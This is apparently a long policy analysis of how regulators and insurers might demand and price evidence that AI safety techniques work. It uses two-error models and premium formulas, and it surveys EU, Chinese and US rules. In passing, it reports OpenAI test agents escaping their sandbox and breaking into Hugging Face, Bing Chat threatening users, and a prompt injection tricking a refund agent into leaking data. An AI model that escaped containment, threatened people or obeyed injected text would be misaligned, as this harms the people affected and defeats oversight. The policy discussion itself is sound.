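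None of the other American laws rewards a company for passing an outside check. Illinois requires an independent audit. It accepts compliance with an equivalent federal regime in place of its own rules, but only if that regime also requires independent audits.

### The White House accord and federal proposals

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on controlling the risks of advanced AI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No federal law requires such audits yet. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

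The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor could still produce useful evidence, depending on what the auditor examines and how much the company publishes. But Illinois probably could not accept the accord in place of its own audits, because a federal regime qualifies only if it requires audits.

Congress and other states may go further. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the IVOs that large developers hire. A Virginia law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether a system of IVOs would be feasible.

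### Whether any law requires proof that a technique works

None of these laws requires proof that a particular safety technique reduces harm. The EU's Code comes closest, because developers that sign it have to attack their own safeguards and compare the risk with and without them. In China, the tests cover what a service does, not which safeguard produced the result. Compliance with the American state laws mostly depends on whether a developer has published a plan and followed it.

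Legislators could require proof that safeguards work without writing a particular technique into law, as the Code partly does. They would still have to decide how strict the test should be.

The laws will also add less to public knowledge than they could. The AI Office receives Model Reports with few redactions, but developers must publish only summaries, and only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Illinois exempts auditors' working papers and unredacted reports held by the state from its freedom of information law. Regulators could keep working jailbreaks private and still publish miss rates for named filter versions, which reviewers could then grade.

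| Regime | What the company has to show | Who checks | If it falls short | Does it test whether safeguards work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for the largest models | Tests of the risks and safeguards, with reasons for accepting the remaining risk | The developer, usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office | Under the AI Act, recalls and fines of up to 3% of turnover | Yes, mostly as a package and to a level the developer sets |
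| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Results against thresholds set in advance | Mostly the provider; an outside body for some products | Fines or withdrawal from the market | Only as part of the whole system |
| China's security assessment | Scores of at least 90% and 95%, and no more than 5% wrongly refused | The company or a contractor, then the cyberspace authorities | It can't lawfully offer the service to the public | Only through the service's score on stored questions |
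| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A published plan and summaries of risk assessments | State authorities | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus an annual audit from 2028 | An independent auditor and the attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No, the auditor checks compliance with the plan |
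| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing, unless the company chooses an audit | An auditor, which the state may have designated as an IVO | No penalty for going without an audit | Depends on the auditor's methods |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an external auditor, by promise | The auditor and a federal overseer | Nothing that a court can enforce | Its reported terms set no test |

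## How much proof a regulator should demand

A regulator judging a safety technique can accept one that fails or reject one that works. Demanding more proof makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so the right amount depends on how much harm each mistake does and how well the available tests distinguish good techniques from bad ones.

### Weighing the two errors

Suppose developers submit 1,000 techniques and 30% of them work. The regulator has to define "work" in advance, for instance as cutting invented refunds by at least half. The developers' own test passes 90% of the techniques that work and 40% of those that don't, perhaps because the developers chose the benchmark. So 270 techniques that work and 280 that don't will pass, and a pass raises the regulator's confidence that a technique works from 30% to only 49%.

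An independent test passes 240 of the 300 working techniques (80%) and 35 of the 700 useless ones (5%). If the regulator requires only this test, a pass raises the chance that a technique works from 30% to 87%. If the regulator requires both tests and their errors are independent, 216 working techniques and 14 useless ones pass, and the chance rises to 94%.

A regulator should accept a technique when the expected harm from wrongly accepting it is lower than the expected harm from wrongly rejecting it. If *A* is the harm from a wrong acceptance and *R* the harm from a wrong rejection, the regulator should accept when its confidence that the technique works is above *A* / (*A* + *R*). If a wrong acceptance does nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection, that threshold is 90%, and only the two tests together give enough confidence to exceed it. In the table, each wrong rejection counts as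 1 and each wrong acceptance as 9.

| Rule | Working techniques accepted | Useless techniques accepted | Working techniques rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Require the developer's test | 270 | 280 | 30 | 2,550 |
| Require the independent test | 240 | 35 | 60 | 375 |
| Require both | 216 | 14 | 84 | 210 |

Using the independent test alone is worse than rejecting every technique, even though 87% of the techniques that pass it work. Adding the developer's test, though weak, is worthwhile because it rejects 21 more useless techniques while also rejecting 24 working ones. It also costs the regulator almost nothing, since the developer has usually run it already.

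The 94% depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If both use the same benchmark, a useless technique that passes one will probably pass the other. The pair still meets the bar if 24 of the 35 useless techniques that pass the independent test also pass the developer's, but not if all 35 do. The 94% also depends on the assumption that 30% of submissions work, and nobody knows the true share for AI safety techniques. If only 10% worked, passing both tests would give 80% confidence. At least 20% must work for the pair to meet the bar.

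How much worse a wrong acceptance is than a wrong rejection depends on what the regulator is deciding. If it is only letting a shop use a filter, a useless one wastes the shop's money and may make its staff careless. The two errors might then be about equally bad, so the regulator needs to be 50% sure that the filter works, and the independent test alone is enough. Requiring every firm to use the filter multiplies the waste if it is useless. When the filter is the main reason for releasing a model that could otherwise help somebody make a biological weapon, a wrong acceptance might be 99 times as bad as a wrong rejection, so the regulator needs to be 99% sure. Reaching that level would take a third test as good as the independent one, and the regulator would then reject 127 of the 300 techniques that work.

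*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also ties the strength of evidence required to the seriousness of the consequences. When the evidence falls short, the paper allows the regulator to obtain better evidence or narrow the use instead of rejecting the system. For example, evidence that an AI system can draft messages for a clinician to review does not show that it can safely advise patients by itself.

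In practice, regulators may demand more proof than the potential harms justify, because journalists can find the victims when an accepted technique fails, while the people a rejected technique would have protected usually never learn of it.

### The dispute over waiting for evidence

The model assumes that someone has run the tests. For many AI risks nobody has, and researchers disagree about whether governments should act anyway.

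One side calls for "evidence-based AI policy". When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, he said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal policy" to address it. This caution is sensible for rules that require a specific technique. In the example above, a regulator that required an untested technique would be wrong 70% of the time. Such a rule is also hard to repeal, because the companies selling the technique will defend it.

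Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high bar can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed, for several reasons:

- Companies disclose selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.
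- Some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but the same model may still express subtler biases.
- A harm that has never happened leaves no data, however likely it is.

They also point out that industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all argued that the science was too uncertain to justify action. S. J. Green, who helped a tobacco company delay regulation as its head of research, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, draws the same parallel but admits it is limited because some leaders of AI companies draw attention to the risks themselves.

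Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, limit what companies may sell or deploy. Process rules, such as nutrition labeling requirements, make companies document and report what they do. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, commissioning outside risk assessments, documenting how to shut a system down, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

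The two-error model supports this distinction. If wrongly requiring an incident report does a tenth as much harm as wrongly failing to require one, the regulator needs only about a 9% probability that the requirement is warranted. It could pass that rule on little more than a reasonable suspicion.

Supporters of the evidence-based approach can answer that they never opposed rules of this kind. Their high standard applies to highly committal policy, and they also favour testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. They can add that process rules take up the time of the few people qualified to write and check reports, and that the public may mistake a published safety plan for proof that the plan works.

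Casper and colleagues respond that the burden is light, since leading developers have already promised to do many of these things. Critics also fear that the information will lead to tougher rules later. They reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

The two sides disagree less about reporting rules than their language suggests. They disagree more about substantive rules against harms that nobody has yet seen, such as a model helping to cause an epidemic. Waiting for conclusive evidence of such a harm could mean waiting until it happens. But a reason to fear an epidemic isn't evidence that a particular safeguard would prevent one, so the case for restricting a dangerous model may be stronger than the case for requiring a particular filter.

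An if-then rule could get round part of the disagreement. A regulator might announce that if two outside laboratories find that a type of filter halves successful attacks under adaptive testing, every large developer must adopt one a year later. Sceptics and enthusiasts can both accept the rule, since each group expects the tests to support its view. Developers could prevent the condition from being met by denying the laboratories access, so the rule would also need to require access.

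### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose reviewers estimate a 60% chance that a model's safeguards are good enough. The model stays off the market if the developer has to prove safety, but goes on sale if the government has to prove danger.

Wasil and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", which would put the burden of proof on developers of high-risk AI. A developer would have to show that each risk stays below the regulator's limit, and the absence of known problems would not be enough. The idea comes from other industries, such as nuclear power, where designers of American reactors have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The developer's case would also cover how it runs its business, including how well it protects the model from theft, how staff respond to safety concerns, and whether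 it could shut a dangerous system down quickly. Regulators could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already assesses nuclear plants' safety culture through site visits, interviews and staff surveys.

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the information. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. A government that had to prove danger would need the developer's help to do it.

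The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because reactor engineers can estimate the chance of core damage from long records of pump and valve failures, and AI developers have no such records. A figure like one in 100,000 would mostly reflect the developers' assumptions. A regulator that applied such a limit strictly might approve nothing, while a more lenient one would be approving models based on numbers that nobody could check. Putting the burden of proof on developers also favours rich ones, because a small company with a safe product may not be able to afford to prove that it is safe.

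Bills and drafts in the United States differ sharply on how much proof to demand. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, puts the burden on the developer. Companies would need authorisation from a new federal department to develop certain advanced models and approval before deploying them (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026). The head of the department would decide what counts as "advanced" and could change the threshold over time (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). The bill was still in committee that autumn.

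A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with Congress does nearly the opposite. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable disaster in the near future that would kill or badly injure over 50 people or cause losses above $1 billion. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that its developer no longer controlled. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge, which it would probably fail to do with the 60% model.

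A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary decisions, and the burden could reasonably be lighter for a model already in use than for a new one. But the draft would apply the same demanding test before release, when stopping a model does the least damage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train models or use them internally, independent testing, and government power to block unsafe models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked many of these proposals but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported was the earlier draft, which would do none of this.

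### Should there be an FDA for AI?

An approval agency would permanently place the burden of proof on developers. As with drugs, a company could not sell its product until officials had reviewed the evidence and approved the sale. Hatheway makes this comparison, noting that drug companies must run clinical trials under FDA rules while AI companies test their products in private.

The strongest argument for an agency is that it would lead to tests that nobody runs now. Most deployers are too small to make a filter's seller pay for a trial, but an agency that controlled access to the market could. It could also set the scoring rules before the test and see results that a seller would rather not advertise. The FDA has some experience with software of this kind, having authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). That report favours seriously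 considering approval regulation for the most advanced models but argues that governments are not ready for it. It calls three of its recommendations urgent and says governments should seriously pursue four more before approval begins.

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) argues that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI models, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many companies shape a system between training and use. For example, a deployer can give a model new instructions and access to a payment system the day after it is approved.

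Choosing when to require approval is also difficult. A drug does little harm before it is sold, so the FDA can wait until the company wants to sell it. An AI model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it or using it to write software. An agency that checked models only before sale would miss these earlier harms, which is presumably why Amodei wants assessments before training and internal use too. But a regulator that has to approve every training run must make far more decisions with less evidence for each, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

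Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, raise a more basic objection, Common Dreams reports. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". To illustrate this with the two-error model, suppose 30% of submitted models are safe, and the agency's test passes 80% of the safe ones and 70% of the unsafe ones. A pass would then raise confidence that a model is safe from 30% to 33%, while the public would see an approved model. An honest agency with that test would have to reject everything, and an agency under pressure from companies and politicians might lower its standard of proof instead.

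The weight this objection deserves depends on the product. Testers can measure how often a shop's chatbot invents refunds, so an agency could do useful work there. Tests of whether a very capable model would subvert its developer are much closer to the bad test in the example, since the model may recognise them. But a full approval process is hardest to justify for the shop's chatbot, because its mistakes cost little and a court can make the shop pay for them. An agency might do best to start between these cases, with systems that advise patients or control payments, where mistakes are serious and testers can count them.

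American politics makes an FDA for AI unlikely before 2029. In July 2026, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, had ruled out formal licensing. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not criticise it. Senators negotiating a separate bill want a federal power to block unsafe models, a legal duty of care for AI companies, and federal law that overrides state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

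Aviation may be a better model than medicine. According to The Decoder, Amodei has pointed to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires aircraft to pass technical inspections, and has called for outside testers to check models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Aviation regulators look at how a machine is built as well as at trial results. This helps when disasters are too rare to measure in a trial, but it works best when engineers understand the machine, and they understand AI models much less well than aircraft.

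### Conditional approval

A regulator with 87% confidence and a 90% bar doesn't have to choose between a permanent yes and a permanent no. It can grant conditional approval, which is permission on incomplete evidence that lapses unless better evidence follows. Medicine's accelerated approval works in a similar way. For a shop's chatbot that issues refunds and relies on a filter to prevent invented ones, the terms might be:

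| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Refunds of up to $100 in one shop's chatbot, for up to 50,000 conversations a month |
| Safeguards outside the model | The payment software rejects any refund above the limit, whatever the chatbot asks for |
| Evidence due | Results of a randomised rollout within six months, with an outsider doing the analysis and the scoring rules fixed in advance |
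| Suspension | The shop switches off the filter, hides an incident or changes the model without telling the regulator |
| Expiry | The approval ends after six months unless the regulator renews it |

The limits have to contain the damage while still allowing enough conversations to produce the evidence. Suppose the unfiltered chatbot invents a refund once in 1,000 conversations. A trial needs about 47,000 conversations in each arm, or 94,000 in total, to detect a drop to half that rate. At 50,000 conversations a month, the trial finishes in two months, during which the chatbot invents about 71 refunds worth at most $7,100. If a cautious regulator allowed only 5,000 a month, the trial would take about 19 months, and the approval would expire long before it finished.

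Nobody should run a controlled trial of a filter against biological weapons, because half the users would have an unfiltered model. The regulator could instead restrict access to vetted users and ask for tests in which outsiders adapt their attacks to the filter. That evidence would be weaker, and a single failure could cause irreversible harm, so conditional approval suits limited and reversible harms much better than catastrophic ones.

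#### What should trigger withdrawal

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI, would let regulators suspend or revoke a certificate in four cases: a material incident, evidence that turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, a change that takes the system beyond its approved scope, and a change in the regulator's limits. The last could end the approval of a system that hasn't changed, so companies would reasonably want notice. The proposal would also have each revocation published immediately, so that insurers and customers stop relying on the certificate.

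Ending the whole approval after every change would discourage useful updates. Srivastava (2026) suggests in *R-BED* that each piece of evidence carry an expiry date, the exact version of the system tested, and a list of the parts of the system that the evidence depends on. If the shop replaces its model, the filter's test results lapse, but the evidence that the payment software enforces the $100 limit still stands. Srivastava, an independent researcher, worked through the method on an invented refund system and says nobody has validated it in practice.

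Missing evidence should also end an approval, preferably automatically, so that the developer has to persuade the regulator to renew it. If the regulator has to withdraw approval instead, it bears the burden of proof, and the developer gains from every month of delay.

#### Why withdrawal is hard

Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose the regulator conditionally approves the 275 techniques that passed the independent test, and each then takes a second test of the same quality. Those that pass have a 99% chance of working. About 81 fail, but 48 of those work, so a technique that fails still has a 59% chance of working. If the regulator requires 90% confidence, it should withdraw approval from the techniques that fail, but a developer can truthfully tell a court or a newspaper that its technique probably works.

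The other difficulties grow with the number of users. After a year of using a model, a shop may have dismissed the staff who handled refunds, and its customers may expect an answer at midnight. If thousands of firms rely on one model, withdrawing it disrupts all of them on the same day and may push them towards a replacement that nobody has tested. The firms' owners will lobby for an extension, and the regulator will have to explain why a system it approved is now too dangerous. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also keep running it whatever the regulator decides.

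If the regulator decides that a filter doesn't meet the standard, it should usually withdraw the permission that depended on the filter, in this case to issue refunds without a human, and leave the filter running until the shop has something better. If the shop simply removes the filter, customers may lose whatever protection it gave.

Regulators can make withdrawal easier by planning for it at the start. They could limit the number of customers until the evidence is available, since it is easier to withdraw a product from 50 shops than from 5,000. They could also require each shop to keep a tested fallback, such as a queue for human staff, and the developer to set money aside for customers who have to switch. Regulators could then withdraw approval in steps, first banning new customers, then lowering refund limits, and ordering a full stop only if the problem is urgent. These requirements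 make conditional approval more expensive for developers, and some would prefer to wait and finish the tests.

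## How insurers turn safety evidence into prices and conditions

A regulator can wait for better evidence, but an insurer has to price the risk when it sells a policy. Most insurers have not done this for AI. Under silent coverage, a policy covers AI losses through its general terms without mentioning AI. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that in March 2026 such policies accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision.

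An insurer that never asks about AI can't reward evidence of safety, so a firm with a well-tested filter pays the same as one with no filter. Insurers may also be too relaxed about the risk. In a survey of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The underwriters may have picked better-run firms, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and partly a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

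### The market in late 2026

#### Exclusions for generative AI

Many US insurers have asked regulators for permission to stop covering AI under general liability policies, which businesses buy in case they injure someone or damage property. Most of these policies use wording from a unit of the data company Verisk, which issued three optional exclusions in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

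| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the part of a policy that covers products and completed work |

The forms would matter to a company in Google's position. The solar firm Wolf River Electric is suing Google for more than $110 million, alleging that Google's AI search summaries described a nonexistent state lawsuit against the firm. The forms would matter less to Air Canada, because a general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid for an invented refund, which is neither an injury nor property damage.

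Some insurers want broader exclusions. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an insurer might try to refuse a claim from a customer who slipped on a wet floor after a chatbot told them the shop was open.

The number of filings doesn't show how many policies exclude AI risks, because a filing only lets an insurer use a form in one state. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers all sought AI exclusions, and that state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, puts the number of exclusion records in force at 2,369. Bloomberg Law gives the same number, spread across 49 states, but describes the rollout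 as limited. AIG, for example, told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

An exclusion makes safety evidence irrelevant because it removes cover for the best-tested chatbot as well as the worst. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should instead require good risk management as a condition of full cover. That seems better when an insurer can check the risk management. Otherwise, an exclusion at least makes clear that the customer needs other cover.

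#### Policies that name AI

Affirmative coverage names AI losses explicitly. Some insurers add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI, and others sell separate policies:

- HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. It would cover water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty installation guide, for example.
- QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for policyholders that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules.
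- Cowbell will sell a policy for smaller US businesses from 1 January 2027. It covers agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, as well as data leaks and inaccurate answers, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

Trout and colleagues put the highest limits on separate policies at $50 million, 1% to 10% of what the largest deployments will need. Definitions also vary. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. An insurer could argue that this describes every large language model.

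#### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Insurers seem to have responded so far mainly by asking more questions. A commentary on Mondaq reports that they are starting to distinguish AI that people supervise from fully autonomous systems. It suggests asking applicants whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system, which controls keep agents out of other systems, and what company policy forbids agents to do. According to *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026), the insurance broker Lockton has warned that transactions by autonomous agents could lead to different underwriting and pricing.

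Insurers have not widely added AI exclusions to cyber policies. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the London law firm Stewarts, explains that the victim of an attack by AI agents may well be insured, because a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible. The company that ran the agents is in a weaker position, because its professional liability policy generally pays only if somebody claims that it did something wrong, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agents. Evidence of careful testing could therefore help the company defend the claim, as well as get a lower premium.

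The payout may also depend on how the policy counts events. Suppose an agent causes 200 losses of $5,000 each, and the policyholder bears the first $10,000 of each event. The insurer pays nothing if each loss is a separate event, but $990,000 if they all count as one.

### What each underwriting step contributes

Underwriting means judging a risk and deciding whether to cover it and on what terms. Suppose a shop applies to insure an AI customer-service agent that looks up accounts and issues refunds. The insurer needs to estimate how often the agent will cause a loss (frequency) and how much each loss will cost (severity).

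In a questionnaire, the insurer asks what the agent can do without a human, who oversees it and how many customers use it. From the answers, the insurer can roughly estimate how severe losses could be and how much use it is covering, but it learns almost nothing about how often losses will occur. The answers can still reveal a dangerous design. Trout and colleagues recommend asking about the "rule of two", which lets an agent do at most two of three things: read untrusted input, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The shop's agent does all three, so a malicious message could trick it into sending out another customer's details. Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and the answers describe the firm on only one day of the year.

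Benchmark scores let the insurer compare the shop's system with others and decide which applicants need a closer look. A system with a high error rate on the benchmark will probably make more mistakes in use. But the insurer can't set a price from the scores, because nobody knows how many more claims to expect at a score of 80% than at 90%.

In a performance evaluation, testers run the shop's own system, with its filters and instructions, on realistic tasks where nobody is attacking it. These tests are the main source of the frequency estimate. If the agent invents a refund in 20 of 100,000 simulated conversations, the insurer can start from a rate of one in 5,000. Trout and colleagues see such tests as a stand-in for actuarial tables, which insurers build from past claims. An advantage of the tests is that they describe the current system instead of an average of older ones.

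Red teaming helps the insurer estimate the worst plausible loss. If a week of attacks extracts one customer's address, a claim will probably be small, but if it extracts the whole customer database, one claim could use up the policy limit. Red teaming doesn't show how often real attackers will try, so it does much less to help the insurer estimate how often claims will occur.

**Fault injection**, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing, means deliberately breaking part of a system to see whether the damage spreads. Testers might feed the agent corrupted order records showing that every customer is owed $100, then count the refunds it issues before something stops it. The loss is $4,000 if an alarm goes off after 40 refunds, but $400,000 if nobody notices until 4,000 have gone out. The test helps insurers estimate how severe losses could be, and it matters most when several agents pass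 work to one another.

Technical test results go out of date, so the insurer has to repeat the tests. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge meaningfully less when applicants give testers deeper access. This would improve the estimates and reward firms that have little to hide.

### Working out a premium

Trout and colleagues combine these estimates in a formula, which they describe as schematic:

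premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

| Term | Meaning | Shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a loss | $50,000 |
| Probability | Chance of a loss in one interaction | One in a million |
| Exposure | Interactions in a year | 2 million |
| System | Adjustment for the system's features and safeguards | 1.0 |
| Sector | Adjustment for the kind of business | 1.2 |
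| Accumulation | Extra charge for losses that hit many policyholders at once | 1.3 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium the insurer keeps | 20% |

The figures are invented. The first three terms give an expected loss of $50,000 × 0.000001 × 2,000,000 = $100,000 a year, or two losses of $50,000 each. The sector and accumulation factors raise this to $156,000, and dividing by 0.8 gives a premium of $195,000.

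The formula uses interactions instead of the usual proxies, such as revenue or number of staff. A shop that moves its agent from a trial to all its customers could go from 2 million interactions to 4 million while its revenue stayed the same, and its premium should double to $390,000. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get usage data from the model provider, much as some motor insurers collect driving data from vehicles.

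There is no separate term for the insurer's running costs, so the 20% margin of $39,000 has to cover staff, commission and testing as well as profit. Four rounds of tests at $10,000 each would use it all. A shop with 20,000 interactions would pay only $1,950, less than the cost of one round. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to use certificates or automated tests for small customers.

Average severity can also conceal rare, very large losses. Suppose that 99 of every 100 losses cost $10,000 and the other costs $4.01 million. The average is still $50,000, but in a typical year the shop has two small claims and the policy looks very profitable. If the insurer caps its payment at $1 million per loss, the average falls to $19,900 and the premium to about $78,000. The shop then bears the other $3.01 million of the large loss. Low limits therefore make policies much cheaper to offer when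 insurers know little about the worst cases.

### What a clean test does to the price

The most uncertain number in the example is the one-in-a-million probability. Even if the shop's agent completes a million realistic tests without a failure, the rule of three rules out only failure rates above about three in a million. At that rate, the shop should pay $585,000 instead of $195,000.

Insurers can charge less than the highest premium the evidence allows. If an insurer starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, its average estimate after a million tests without a failure is almost exactly one in a million, which gives a premium of $195,000. Some policies will turn out worse than the estimate and others better, but across many policies the errors roughly cancel if they are independent.

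The insurer also learns from claims. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance of five or more losses in the first year is only about 5%, compared with about 71% if the rate is three in a million. The insurer would notice its loss ratio too, which is the claims it pays divided by the premiums it earns. Six losses at $60,000 each (the $50,000 average with the sector factor) come to $360,000, a loss ratio of 185%. But lawsuits can take years to settle, and by then the shop may have replaced the model.

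Competition makes the uncertainty worse because the insurers that win the most business may be the ones that underestimate the risk. If one insurer quotes $195,000 and a more cautious one quotes $585,000 on the same test results, the shop will buy the cheaper policy.

### Discounts for safeguards

An insurer can reward a safeguard by lowering the system factor. A 25% discount for a good output filter lowers the factor to 0.75, which cuts the premium from $195,000 to $146,250. If the filter costs less than $48,750 a year, the discount alone pays for it.

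Figures for the size of safety discounts come from other kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers' premiums have varied by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. These figures don't show whether the safeguards that insurers reward reduce losses.

A discount also roughly indicates how far the insurer trusts the seller's claims. If a filter really prevented 95% of the shop's losses, the fair premium would be $9,750. An insurer that offers a 25% discount is acting as if the claim had about a one in four chance of being true and the filter otherwise had no benefit. The insurer may have other reasons to offer a smaller discount, such as keeping part of the saving as profit, but better evidence should lead to larger discounts.

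Insurers can easily count a safeguard twice. If the shop's filter was on during the performance evaluation, the one-in-a-million rate already includes its effect, and taking a further 25% off would be a mistake. The system factor suits safeguards whose effect the tests can't measure, such as a well-rehearsed plan for shutting the agent down, which reduces the size of losses rather than their frequency.

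Some safeguards also deserve more credit than others. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, keeps the agent's commands separate from the material it reads, which provides a guarantee by design. Other defences look for suspicious text, and a creative attacker may get past them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge different prices for the two approaches, which would give formal proofs a monetary value.

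### Four standards an insurer might rely on

Testing every applicant is expensive, so insurers may prefer to rely on a standard that somebody else has checked. Trout and colleagues compare four such standards. Their comparison should be read with some caution because the lead author and two others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops and sells one of the four, AIUC-1. They disclose this and say that other co-authors reviewed the comparison for fairness.

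| Standard | Who issues it | How prescriptive it is | Performance tests | Update cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Low: high-level principles for managing AI | Requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark | Several years, probably five |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, the US government's standards institute | Moderate: suggests technical controls but requires none | Recommends reliability testing but sets no pass mark | Several years |
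| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | High: detailed controls, mainly for cybersecurity | Requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | High: detailed controls for AI agents in business use | Requires systems to reach set scores every quarter | Quarterly |

Companies can get certified against all of these except NIST's framework, which is voluntary guidance.

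The standards differ in how they treat invented facts, the problem behind Air Canada's refund. ISO 42001 doesn't mention them and only requires the organisation to define how it will check its system. NIST's framework names the problem and recommends ways to measure and reduce it. STAR for AI has a general control for invalid outputs. AIUC-1 calls for specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether an answer has a source, and an outside test that the system has to pass.

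An ISO 42001 certificate is some evidence of how a company manages AI, but it doesn't give the insurer a number to use in a pricing formula. AIUC-1 testing could supply one, but a pass alone would not be enough. If the pass mark were one failure in 1,000 conversations, a system that failed once in 1,100 and one that failed once in 100,000 would both be certified. The insurer needs the test results and needs to know which version of the system was tested.

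Trout and colleagues acknowledge that AIUC-1 is narrower, more burdensome and somewhat prone to change, and that it doesn't cover the controls of the companies that supply the underlying models. NIST's framework will probably carry more weight in American courts, where judges have tended to refer to NIST's cybersecurity framework rather than the equivalent ISO standard. An insurer that expects to defend its customers in court might therefore care about NIST's framework even though it doesn't help set prices.

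The choice of headings also favours AIUC-1, since frequent updates and set scores are its main selling points. The comparison has no claims data for any of the four standards. Until someone collects it, insurers can tell which standard requires more but not which one's users have fewer losses. Insurers' own interests in the standards they promote raise further problems.

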